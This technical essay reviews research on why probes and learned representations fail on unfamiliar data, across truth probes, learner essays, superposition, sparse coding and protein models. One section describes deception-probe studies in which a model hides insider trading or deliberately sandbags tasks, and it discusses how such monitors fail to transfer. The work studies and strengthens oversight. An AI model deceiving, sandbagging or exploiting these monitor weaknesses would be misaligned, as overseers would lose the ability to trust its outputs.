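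Perplexity doesn't explain all of the results either. Translation lowered AUC sharply without measurably raising perplexity. Negation left perplexity and activation-probe scores about the same but lowered P(True), so the information seems to have remained in the activations while the model's answers got worse. Earlier probes had failed on negated statements, and Haller and colleagues reasonably conclude that the probes themselves caused those failures.

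Separability also fell on MMLU questions that the model answered correctly in their original form. The slope was −0.67 for those questions and −0.53 for the full set, so a correct benchmark answer did not indicate a more robust representation.

A topic's coverage in the pretraining data did not explain its robustness. Haller and colleagues used the perplexity of the original questions as a stand-in for coverage. Questions on US history had a low perplexity of 6.3 but a steep slope of −1.80, while those on electrical engineering had a perplexity of 19.3 and a slope of only −0.20. Haller and colleagues suggest that more training text may do little to improve robustness.

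The comparison is not enough to support that suggestion. The history questions were more than ten times as long as the engineering ones, and long passages give a model more context, which lowers perplexity. Electrical engineering also started with an AUC of 0.64, so it had little room to fall. Haller and colleagues excluded their smallest Llama model from the comparison of sizes for the same reason. Perplexity also measures how familiar the wording is, which may be a poor guide to how often the model encountered the underlying fact.

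### Rating learners' essays

A language learner's proficiency is less clear-cut than truth. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, tested whether seven embedding models encode proficiency in a form that carries over between languages. They used 6,049 essays from nine collections in seven languages, rated on the European scale from A1 for beginners to C2 for near-native users, with C1 and C2 combined.

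Their measure, quadratic weighted kappa, penalises a rating by the square of its distance from the right one:

$$\kappa=1-\frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is the share of essays with true level $i$ and predicted level $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance-level agreement gives 0.

When the training and test essays came from the same mixture of collections, the best probes reached a kappa of about 0.7. When the researchers held out a whole collection for testing, performance fell for every type of probe. The average kappa across all models, probes and layers dropped from 0.587 to 0.379. A crude baseline that used only essay, sentence and word length dropped from 0.446 to 0.336, so the probes' average lead over this baseline shrank from 0.141 to 0.043.

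Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan conclude that the probes had learned features of particular collections, such as topic and language. That is plausible, but a kappa of 0.379 is still well above chance, and the two conditions don't measure quite the same thing, because some collections contain mostly advanced writers and others mostly beginners. Based on the number of essays at each level, a program that recognised only the collection and always gave its average level would reach a kappa of about 0.23 on the full mixture, but 0 within any one collection. Part of the drop therefore comes from removing an easy way to score above chance, which the probes may or may not have used.

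The collections also label proficiency in different ways. Three raters judged each Arabic essay, 37 crowd-sourced judges compared one set of English essays in pairs, and one Portuguese collection used the level of the course the student was attending. Even a perfect measure of proficiency would not match some of these labels. Having the same raters grade a sample from every collection would show how much these differences matter.

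### Deception on another dataset

Deception probes have a similar problem. In the ICML workshop paper *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's responses in role-playing scenarios where it had a chance to lie. They tested the probe on three other datasets. In two, the model plays a trader who may hide its use of insider information, either in a report or when someone asks directly. In the third, called sandbagging, the model receives instructions to underperform deliberately on some tasks.

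The probe's AUROC was 0.706 on the reports, 0.874 on the direct questions and 0.606 on sandbagging, which is not far above chance. Probes trained on the new datasets reached 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869. Unlike with the altered true and false statements, the information needed to separate the responses was still easy to read, but the original probe used the wrong direction.

Yoo and Skapars looked for a better direction using the principal components of the role-playing activations, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. From the top 100, a search program repeatedly added the component that most improved the probe's score on a new dataset. The probe's weights still came only from role-playing data. AUROC rose to 0.929 on the reports, with an average of 15 components, and to 0.832 on sandbagging, with an average of 14. Both scores were close to those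 of probes trained on those datasets.

The search used labels from the new dataset to choose the components, so these scores show what is possible, not what a monitor would achieve on unlabelled data. Yoo and Skapars also selected components without those labels, by having a language model read example responses for each component and rate how likely that component was to be useful elsewhere. The 19 highest-rated components scored 0.881 on the reports, which closed 78% of the gap to the search, but only 0.662 on sandbagging, which closed 25%.

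The search chose a different small set of components for each dataset. Only five components appeared in more than one set, and none appeared in all three. This result fits a collection of partly shared cues, such as denying or hedging, at least as well as a single general representation of deception. Yoo and Skapars didn't test whether the model uses any of the components.

### No concept, the wrong direction or different labels

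A probe may fail to transfer to new data for at least three reasons. The model may have no general concept of truth or deception. It may have one, but the probe learned a direction specific to its training data. Or the datasets may label different things, so no single concept could fit them all.

A probe trained on the new dataset can show that the information is present, but it would also succeed if the model had a separate concept of truth for each dataset. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) went further and trained one probe on many kinds of truth at once. They used statements about definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics, as well as several kinds of lying. These included sycophantic cases, in which Llama-3.3-70B changed its earlier answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise.

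Probes trained on one of the five kinds of statement worked well on the other four, but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each of them. So a single linear rule on the activations can fit all the datasets, but training on one dataset doesn't find it. As with the two waterbird rules, when a general direction and a specific one fit the training data equally well, the data don't determine which one the probe learns.

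Ying and colleagues also found the domain-specific directions. They removed the general directions and those shared by several domains from the activations, then trained new probes on what was left. These probes still separated true from false in their own domain but were close to chance in others.

However, the joint probe doesn't prove that the model has a general concept. If each domain has its own direction $w_k$ that carries no signal in the others, the sum $\sum_k w_k$ works in all of them. Ying and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and their interventions on a smaller Llama model offer some support for it. Pushing activations along the specific directions raised the odds of a correct answer over an incorrect one by about 5% on average, while pushing them along the general direction lowered the odds by about 7%. Both effects are tiny, and the test contained only factual questions,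 which may have favoured directions found in factual data.

Comparing the directions geometrically doesn't settle the matter either. Researchers have sometimes taken a near-right angle between two truth directions as a sign of separate concepts. Ying and colleagues show that a different measure predicts transfer far better ($R^2=0.98$, against 0.56 for the ordinary cosine):

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A,w_B)=\frac{w_A^\top\Sigma\,w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top\Sigma\,w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top\Sigma\,w_B}}$$

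where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the test activations. This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, so it is hardly surprising that it predicts whether one probe can replace the other. It does show that two directions can look very different and still rank statements alike, if they differ mainly where the activations barely vary.

The best way to distinguish a general direction from a sum of domain-specific ones is to train on many domains and test on a domain left out of training, where a sum should fail. Ying and colleagues cite *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) for results from a similar test. Probes trained on a single dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on other datasets, while probes trained on more than 40 varied datasets transferred robustly. This is evidence for a general component that probes trained on one dataset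 miss, unless the new datasets closely resembled some of the 40.

The labels should be tested separately, on examples where the competing definitions disagree. Ying and colleagues built one such dataset by telling the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that a true statement breaks the instruction and counts as a lie. A probe trained on these labels had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary statements, or 0.72 with its scores reversed. The probe had apparently learned something about literal truth with the sign flipped, so part of its failure came from the labels. Scoring a probe on the same activations against both literal truth and obedience to the instruction would show which of the two it tracks.

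## What changes inside a network on unfamiliar inputs

A probe may fail on new data because it learned the wrong direction, or because something went wrong in the activations themselves. Researchers have evidence of three problems of the second kind: features can interfere with each other when they appear in new combinations, activations can collapse towards a default region, and a network can rely on features that predicted the right answer only in training. Fixing one of these problems may not fix the others.

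### Five features in a plane

Suppose a network in superposition has two dimensions for five features, so their directions overlap. Each feature is 0 or 1. The network gives feature $i$ a unit vector $v_i$, with 72 degrees between neighbouring vectors, and adds the vectors of the active features to get $y$. The simplest way to read feature $i$ is to calculate $v_i\cdot y$.

If only the first feature is active, its own reading is 1. Its two neighbours read $\cos 72^\circ=0.309$, and the other two read −0.809. Any threshold between 0.309 and 1 therefore identifies a single active feature correctly. But if the first and third features are active together, their sum points along the second:

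$$v_1+v_3=2\cos 72^\circ\,v_2=0.618\,v_2$$

| Active features | Reading of 1 | Reading of 2 | Reading of 3 | Reading of 4 | Reading of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1.000 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.809 | 0.309 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.309 | 1.309 | −0.500 | −1.618 | −0.500 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.191 | 0.618 | 0.191 | −0.500 | −0.500 |

In the last row, both active features have a reading of 0.191, which is lower than the reading of an inactive neighbour when only one feature is active. Every threshold that works for single features therefore misses both of them, and a threshold below 0.618 also wrongly reports the second feature as active. The middle row shows that two neighbouring features are read correctly when both are active. Five of the ten possible pairs are neighbours, so half of the new combinations fail.

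Pointing the probe in another direction doesn't help. A linear probe for the first feature has to classify $v_2$, $v_3$, $v_4$ and $v_5$ as inactive, so it must also classify every weighted average of them as inactive. The sum $v_1+v_3$ is one of these averages, with weights of about 0.72 on $v_2$, 0.11 on $v_3$ and 0.17 on $v_5$.

The information is still in $y$, however. Five 0/1 features have 32 combinations, so a program can calculate the vector for each and compare it with $y$. Only the first and third features together give $0.618\,v_2$. The only two combinations that share a vector are no features and all five, which both give zero.

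This search works because each feature is exactly 0 or 1. If features could vary in strength, the second feature alone, at strength 0.618, would give the same vector, and a search for the fewest active features would return that wrong answer.

A network's later layers can have the same problem as the probe, because they also first take weighted sums of the activations. If the first and third features never occur together in training, training does not discourage this arrangement. The taxi network's illegal moves, which Beckmann and colleagues traced to overlapping junction vectors, may be a larger example of this problem.

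### Probes, autoencoders and a search for each input

Barin Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, tested new combinations of features in larger synthetic examples. They generated activations $y=Wz$, where $z$ holds the strengths of all the features and only a few are above zero. The columns of $W$, called the dictionary, are the features' directions. In training, the first feature appeared only with features from one half of the others, and in the test it appeared only with features from the other half. The task was to say whether the first feature's strength was above 0.5.

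They compared three kinds of readout. A linear probe works directly on $y$. A sparse autoencoder learns its own dictionary, along with an encoder that estimates all the strengths in one pass. Sparse coding instead solves a new problem for each input:

$$\min_h\ \tfrac12\lVert y-Wh\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j|h_j|$$

The first term is small when the estimated strengths $h$ reproduce the activations, and the second is small when $h$ has little total activity. Barin Pacela and colleagues solved for $h$ with FISTA, which improves the estimate in repeated small steps.

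With the true dictionary, FISTA's accuracy on new combinations was about 0.97, even with 10,000 features. With a dictionary learned by a classical method, FISTA was more accurate than the linear probe in problems with up to 500 features (0.92 versus 0.83), but less accurate in larger ones. The autoencoders' features had no consistent advantage over the raw activations.

A good score on one task can hide poor recovery of the features as a whole. Barin Pacela and colleagues also measured the average correlation between recovered and true features, where 1 is perfect. Their code page, *Compositional Sparse OOD* (2026), reports that with 10,000 features the linear probe scored below 0.1 on this measure, though its accuracy on the first feature remained surprisingly high. The probe was trained only on labels for that one task, which gave it no information about the other features.

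Different versions of the same paper give conflicting explanations for the autoencoders' failure. The abstract in the UAI 2026 proceedings attributes the failure to the one-pass encoder and reports that solving for each input helps substantially, even with an autoencoder's dictionary. The abstract of the preprint, first posted in March 2026, attributes the failure to the dictionary and reports that the same change does not close the gap. The paper's ICML 2026 listing also attributes the failure to the dictionary.

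The proceedings abstract and the preprint have the same title and five authors, so they are probably two versions of one study. The proceedings abstract may be left over from an earlier draft, since the preprint still calls the encoder the bottleneck when discussing one experiment but concludes from a later one that the dictionary is the bottleneck.

In a later experiment, Barin Pacela and colleagues kept each autoencoder's dictionary and replaced only its encoder with FISTA. Recovery stayed at about 0.15 to 0.4, compared with 0.75 to 0.95 for FISTA with a dictionary from the classical method. The autoencoders had learned the wrong directions, so a better search with FISTA couldn't recover the right features. One type of autoencoder, which allows only a fixed number of active features, was an exception and scored about 0.87 on new combinations.

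The dictionary therefore seems to be the main problem in these tests, but even a perfect dictionary wouldn't remove the encoder's limits. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2025) proves that a one-pass encoder of this kind can't in general recover the features accurately, even when a solution exists.

All these failures come from the readout, because the synthetic activations contained enough information to recover the features. The same could be true of real networks. Suppose a network has a million features, of which 100 are active at once. Ignoring constants, Barin Pacela and colleagues calculate that nonlinear recovery needs about 920 dimensions, while linear recovery of all the features needs about 20,000. A typical language model has 4,096, which by this estimate is enough for nonlinear recovery but not for linear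 recovery. But nobody knows how many features are active at once in a real network, or how closely its activations follow $y=Wz$.

### Collapse towards a default

Suppose 70% of a classifier's training photos show cats and 30% show dogs. If it had to answer without seeing the photo, its best answer would always be a 0.7 probability of a cat. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, call this the optimal constant solution:

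$$f^*=\arg\min_f\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\mathcal L(f,y_i)$$

where $\mathcal L$ is the training loss and $y_i$ are the training labels. They found that as inputs became less like the training data, networks' outputs tended to move towards this constant. The pattern held across eight datasets of images and text and three kinds of loss. Some of the networks predicted a range of values instead of a class, and these predicted a wider range on unfamiliar inputs. The outputs were therefore not just shrinking towards zero.

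This seems to happen because a layer's weights respond mainly to the directions that training inputs occupy. If a layer computes $W\phi+b$ from the representation $\phi$, an unfamiliar input's $\phi$ has a smaller component along those directions, so $W\phi$ is smaller. The effect grows from layer to layer until the output depends mostly on constants such as $b$. In small image networks, Kang and colleagues removed the input's contribution at a late layer and found that the remaining constants produced an output close to the optimal constant solution.

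This is only a tendency. Kang and colleagues found that inputs designed to fool a network can be exceptions. They also studied only inputs with many dimensions, whereas the output of the small network fitted to $x^2$ continued in a straight line, moving further from the right answer.

Protein models show a related change in their activations. *Quantifying uncertainty in protein representations across models and tasks* scores each protein by the share of random sequences among its nearest neighbours in a model's representation space. Unlike the two-dimensional map, this score uses distances in the full space. The paper tested ESM-2 on 14,711 protein domains with measured structures, against 73,555 random sequences. The 652 domains with the worst predicted structures tended to have more random neighbours than the others. This correlation doesn't establish whether a poor representation caused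 each bad prediction.

In *Off-Manifold Collapse in Guided Protein Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the researchers used ESM-2 to design proteins that dissolve more easily in water. They subtracted the model's average activations for poorly soluble proteins from those for highly soluble ones, then added a multiple of the difference while the model filled in masked amino acids. This let them control how far the model moved from ordinary proteins.

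Stronger steering raised predicted solubility from 0.12 to 0.38, but ESMFold's confidence in the resulting structures fell from 0.66 to 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. In one extreme case, ESM-2 produced a useless protein made entirely of glycine, the smallest amino acid, which still received a predicted solubility score of 0.99.

To see what had happened to the activations, Zhang, Liu and colleagues measured how far they were from the average for natural proteins:

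$$M(h)=\frac1L\sum_{i=1}^{L}\sum_{d=1}^{1280}\left(\frac{h_{i,d}-\mu_d}{\sigma_d}\right)^2$$

Here $h_{i,d}$ is activation $d$ at position $i$, and $\mu_d$ and $\sigma_d$ are its mean and standard deviation in natural proteins. The expected score for natural proteins is 1,280. Unsteered designs scored about 1,232. The activations of strongly steered designs had moved towards the average, which lowered their score to about 600, almost the same as the 604 for random amino acid sequences.

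Low values are bad here because each natural protein normally produces its own pattern of high and low activations, and a vector close to the average has lost much of that pattern. The later layers then receive a weaker signal about the particular input, as in Kang and colleagues' networks.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues overstate their result when they call the steered activations statistically indistinguishable from those for random sequences, because their score depends only on distance from the average. Two groups of sequences can be equally far from the average in different directions, and ESM-2 almost certainly represents a chain of glycine differently from a random mixture.

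The solubility predictor, like a probe, is trained on frozen ESM-2 activations. Its high score for the glycine chain is another example of a confident prediction far from the training data. Even when the activations collapse, a model that uses them can still make a confident prediction.

### Features that stop predicting

A network can also go wrong while its representations look perfectly orderly. Zhou, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation*, show this for a training objective that rewards networks for keeping each class compact and the classes far apart. For two equally common classes and representations $z$ that are unit vectors in a plane, the objective is

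$$J=\tfrac12\log\det(I+aM)-\tfrac14\sum_{y\in\{0,1\}}\log\det(I+aM_y)$$

where $M$ is the average of $zz^\top$ over all inputs, $M_y$ is the average over class $y$, and $a$ sets the precision. The first term is large when the vectors spread out, and the sum is small when each class stays compact.

In their example, each input has two 0/1 features. The stable feature $C$ always equals the label, like the shape of a bird. The unstable feature $S$ equals the label in training but may not do so later, like the background. One encoder uses only $C$ and turns it into the vector $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$. Half of all inputs go to each vector, so $M=I/2$, and each class has only one vector. This gives the highest possible value,

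$$J^*=\log(1+a/2)-\tfrac12\log(1+a)$$

An encoder that uses only $S$ produces the same vectors in training, so it also reaches $J^*$. If the relationship between $S$ and the label reverses after training, the two classes stay perfectly separated but every prediction is wrong.

The reversed inputs never occur in training, so this is the same problem as with the two waterbird rules. Zhou and colleagues' second example is more surprising because every test input can also occur in training. Suppose $S$ disagrees with the label with probability $\delta$. The encoder that uses $S$ then falls short of $J^*$ by

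$$\tfrac12\log\left(1+\frac{a^2}{1+a}\,\delta(1-\delta)\right)$$

With $a=4$ and $\delta=0.01$, the encoder that uses $S$ scores 0.278, while the one that uses $C$ scores 0.294. If $S$ disagrees with the label 99% of the time in the test, using $S$ leads to 99% errors and using $C$ leads to none. Perfect optimisation would produce the encoder that uses $C$, because its score is slightly higher. But real training often stops short of the optimum, so it may produce the one that uses $S$ when $S$ is easier to compute.

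Zhou and colleagues also trained an image network with this objective on photos of birds. In training, 95% of waterbirds appeared on water and 95% of landbirds on land. The network correctly classified 57.1% of landbirds on water but only 10.9% of waterbirds on land. The background clearly influenced the network but can't fully explain these results, since a network that used only the background would misclassify almost every bird in both groups. The network may also have favoured the answer "landbird".

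An unstable feature can also make the comparison of old and new probes misleading. If $S$ always reverses in the new data, a probe trained on that data can swap the two labels and get every answer right. The old probe would score high on the old data and low on the new data, while the new probe would score high on the new data. This pattern normally suggests that the network encodes the same information in a different form, but this encoder never represented $C$. To detect the problem, a researcher would need test data in which $S$ varies independently of the label, so that the new probe could do no better than chance.

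### Training data and architecture

Training data doesn't determine what a network does on inputs far from that data, so the architecture should matter more there. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence of this from a comparison of 59 models, most of them models of molecules, materials or proteins. One of its measures is how well each structure's nearest neighbours in one model's representation space agree with those in another's.

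One study compared models on familiar and unfamiliar inputs. A large set of materials counted as familiar because most of the models that use three-dimensional coordinates had trained on it. A set of large and complex molecules counted as unfamiliar. On the materials, models with the same training data resembled each other more than models with the same architecture did, and weak models had learned quite different representations from one another. On the molecules, the models grouped by architecture instead. Nearly all of them performed poorly, yet their representations contained almost the same information.

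Similar representations can be a sign that models have learned well or that they are failing in the same way. Edamadaka and colleagues found that more accurate models had more similar representations on familiar inputs, which could mean that they were finding the same real structure. On unfamiliar inputs, the models had similar representations because they were all missing the same information.

The result depends partly on the measure of agreement. Overall agreement was higher on the unfamiliar molecules, but agreement about nearest neighbours was higher on the familiar materials. Most of the models in this comparison predict energies or forces from the coordinates of atoms, so we can't assume that language models or protein sequence models behave the same way.

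### What the remedies can fix

Edamadaka and colleagues recommend more varied training data as a remedy. One of their best models, UMA Medium, was trained on five datasets that included both materials and molecules. But it was also by far the largest of the models that use atomic coordinates, with 1.4 billion parameters, so we can't tell how much of its success came from the variety of its data.

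More data of the same kind may not help. When Barin Pacela and colleagues increased the training set from 100 to 100,000 examples, most of their sparse autoencoders barely improved, and one type got much worse. Zhou and colleagues' result holds for any finite number of training environments, as long as the background usually goes with the same label in all of them. The useful examples to add are those that break this connection, such as waterbirds on land. Random walks may have helped the taxi network for a similar reason.

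A built-in symmetry gives a firmer guarantee, but for a narrower range of inputs. A molecule's energy doesn't change when the molecule rotates. If a model satisfies $f(Rx)=f(x)$ for every rotation $R$, it will be exactly as accurate on a rotated molecule as on the original, even if that orientation never appeared in training. Edamadaka and colleagues found that models with only a training penalty to encourage the symmetry developed representations much like those of models with it built in.

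However, models with built-in symmetries were among those that did badly on the new molecules, so building in a symmetry doesn't guarantee good predictions on unfamiliar ones. The symmetry also has to hold for the problem being modeled. For example, forcing a protein model to ignore the names of amino acids would remove information about their chemistry.

Solving for the active features separately on each input worked better than any other remedy, but only with the true dictionary, which nobody has for a real network. Barin Pacela and colleagues estimate that, with 4,096 dimensions and ten million possible features, no method can guarantee correct recovery if more than about 185 features are active at once. Better recovery helps only the researcher, because the network's own layers will still decode the combination incorrectly unless someone changes them.

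Detection is more practical because it doesn't require a correct answer, only a warning. Zhang, Liu and colleagues ran each finished protein through ESM-2 again and kept it only if

$$M(h)\ge D-\sqrt{2D}=1229$$

where $D=1280$. Among 128 proteins steered towards higher solubility, the 16% that passed had an average ESMFold confidence of 0.647, compared with 0.401 for the whole group. Their predicted solubility was higher too. The filter gave similar results for proteins steered towards heat resistance, where it kept 20%, and it also worked with another method of guiding the model.

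These results are encouraging for a test that takes so little compute, but the threshold is very strict. Unsteered designs scored 1,226 on average in one set, so roughly half of them would probably fail. ESMFold works from ESM-2 activations, so its confidence is not an independent check, and nobody made the proteins in a laboratory. The filter can't help if there are no good designs left to select, and it doesn't detect activations that move too far outwards.

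Kang and colleagues use the default answer as a safeguard. They trained networks to predict a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. If $p$ is the chance of being right, answering is worthwhile only if $p-4(1-p)>0$, which requires $p>0.8$. With ten equally common classes, a network that has fallen back on its constant prediction predicts a reward of −3.5 for any answer, so it declines. They report good results on unfamiliar images, but the method depends on the network falling back, which it may not do on inputs designed to fool it.

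Detection should also work for some harmful combinations of features. In the five-feature example, the first and third features together give a vector of length 0.618, while any single feature gives a length of 1, so a detector could flag the difference without knowing which features are active. Unstable features are much harder to detect this way. An encoder that relies entirely on the background gives a waterbird on land the same vector as an ordinary landbird, so a detector that examines only the activations can't tell them apart.
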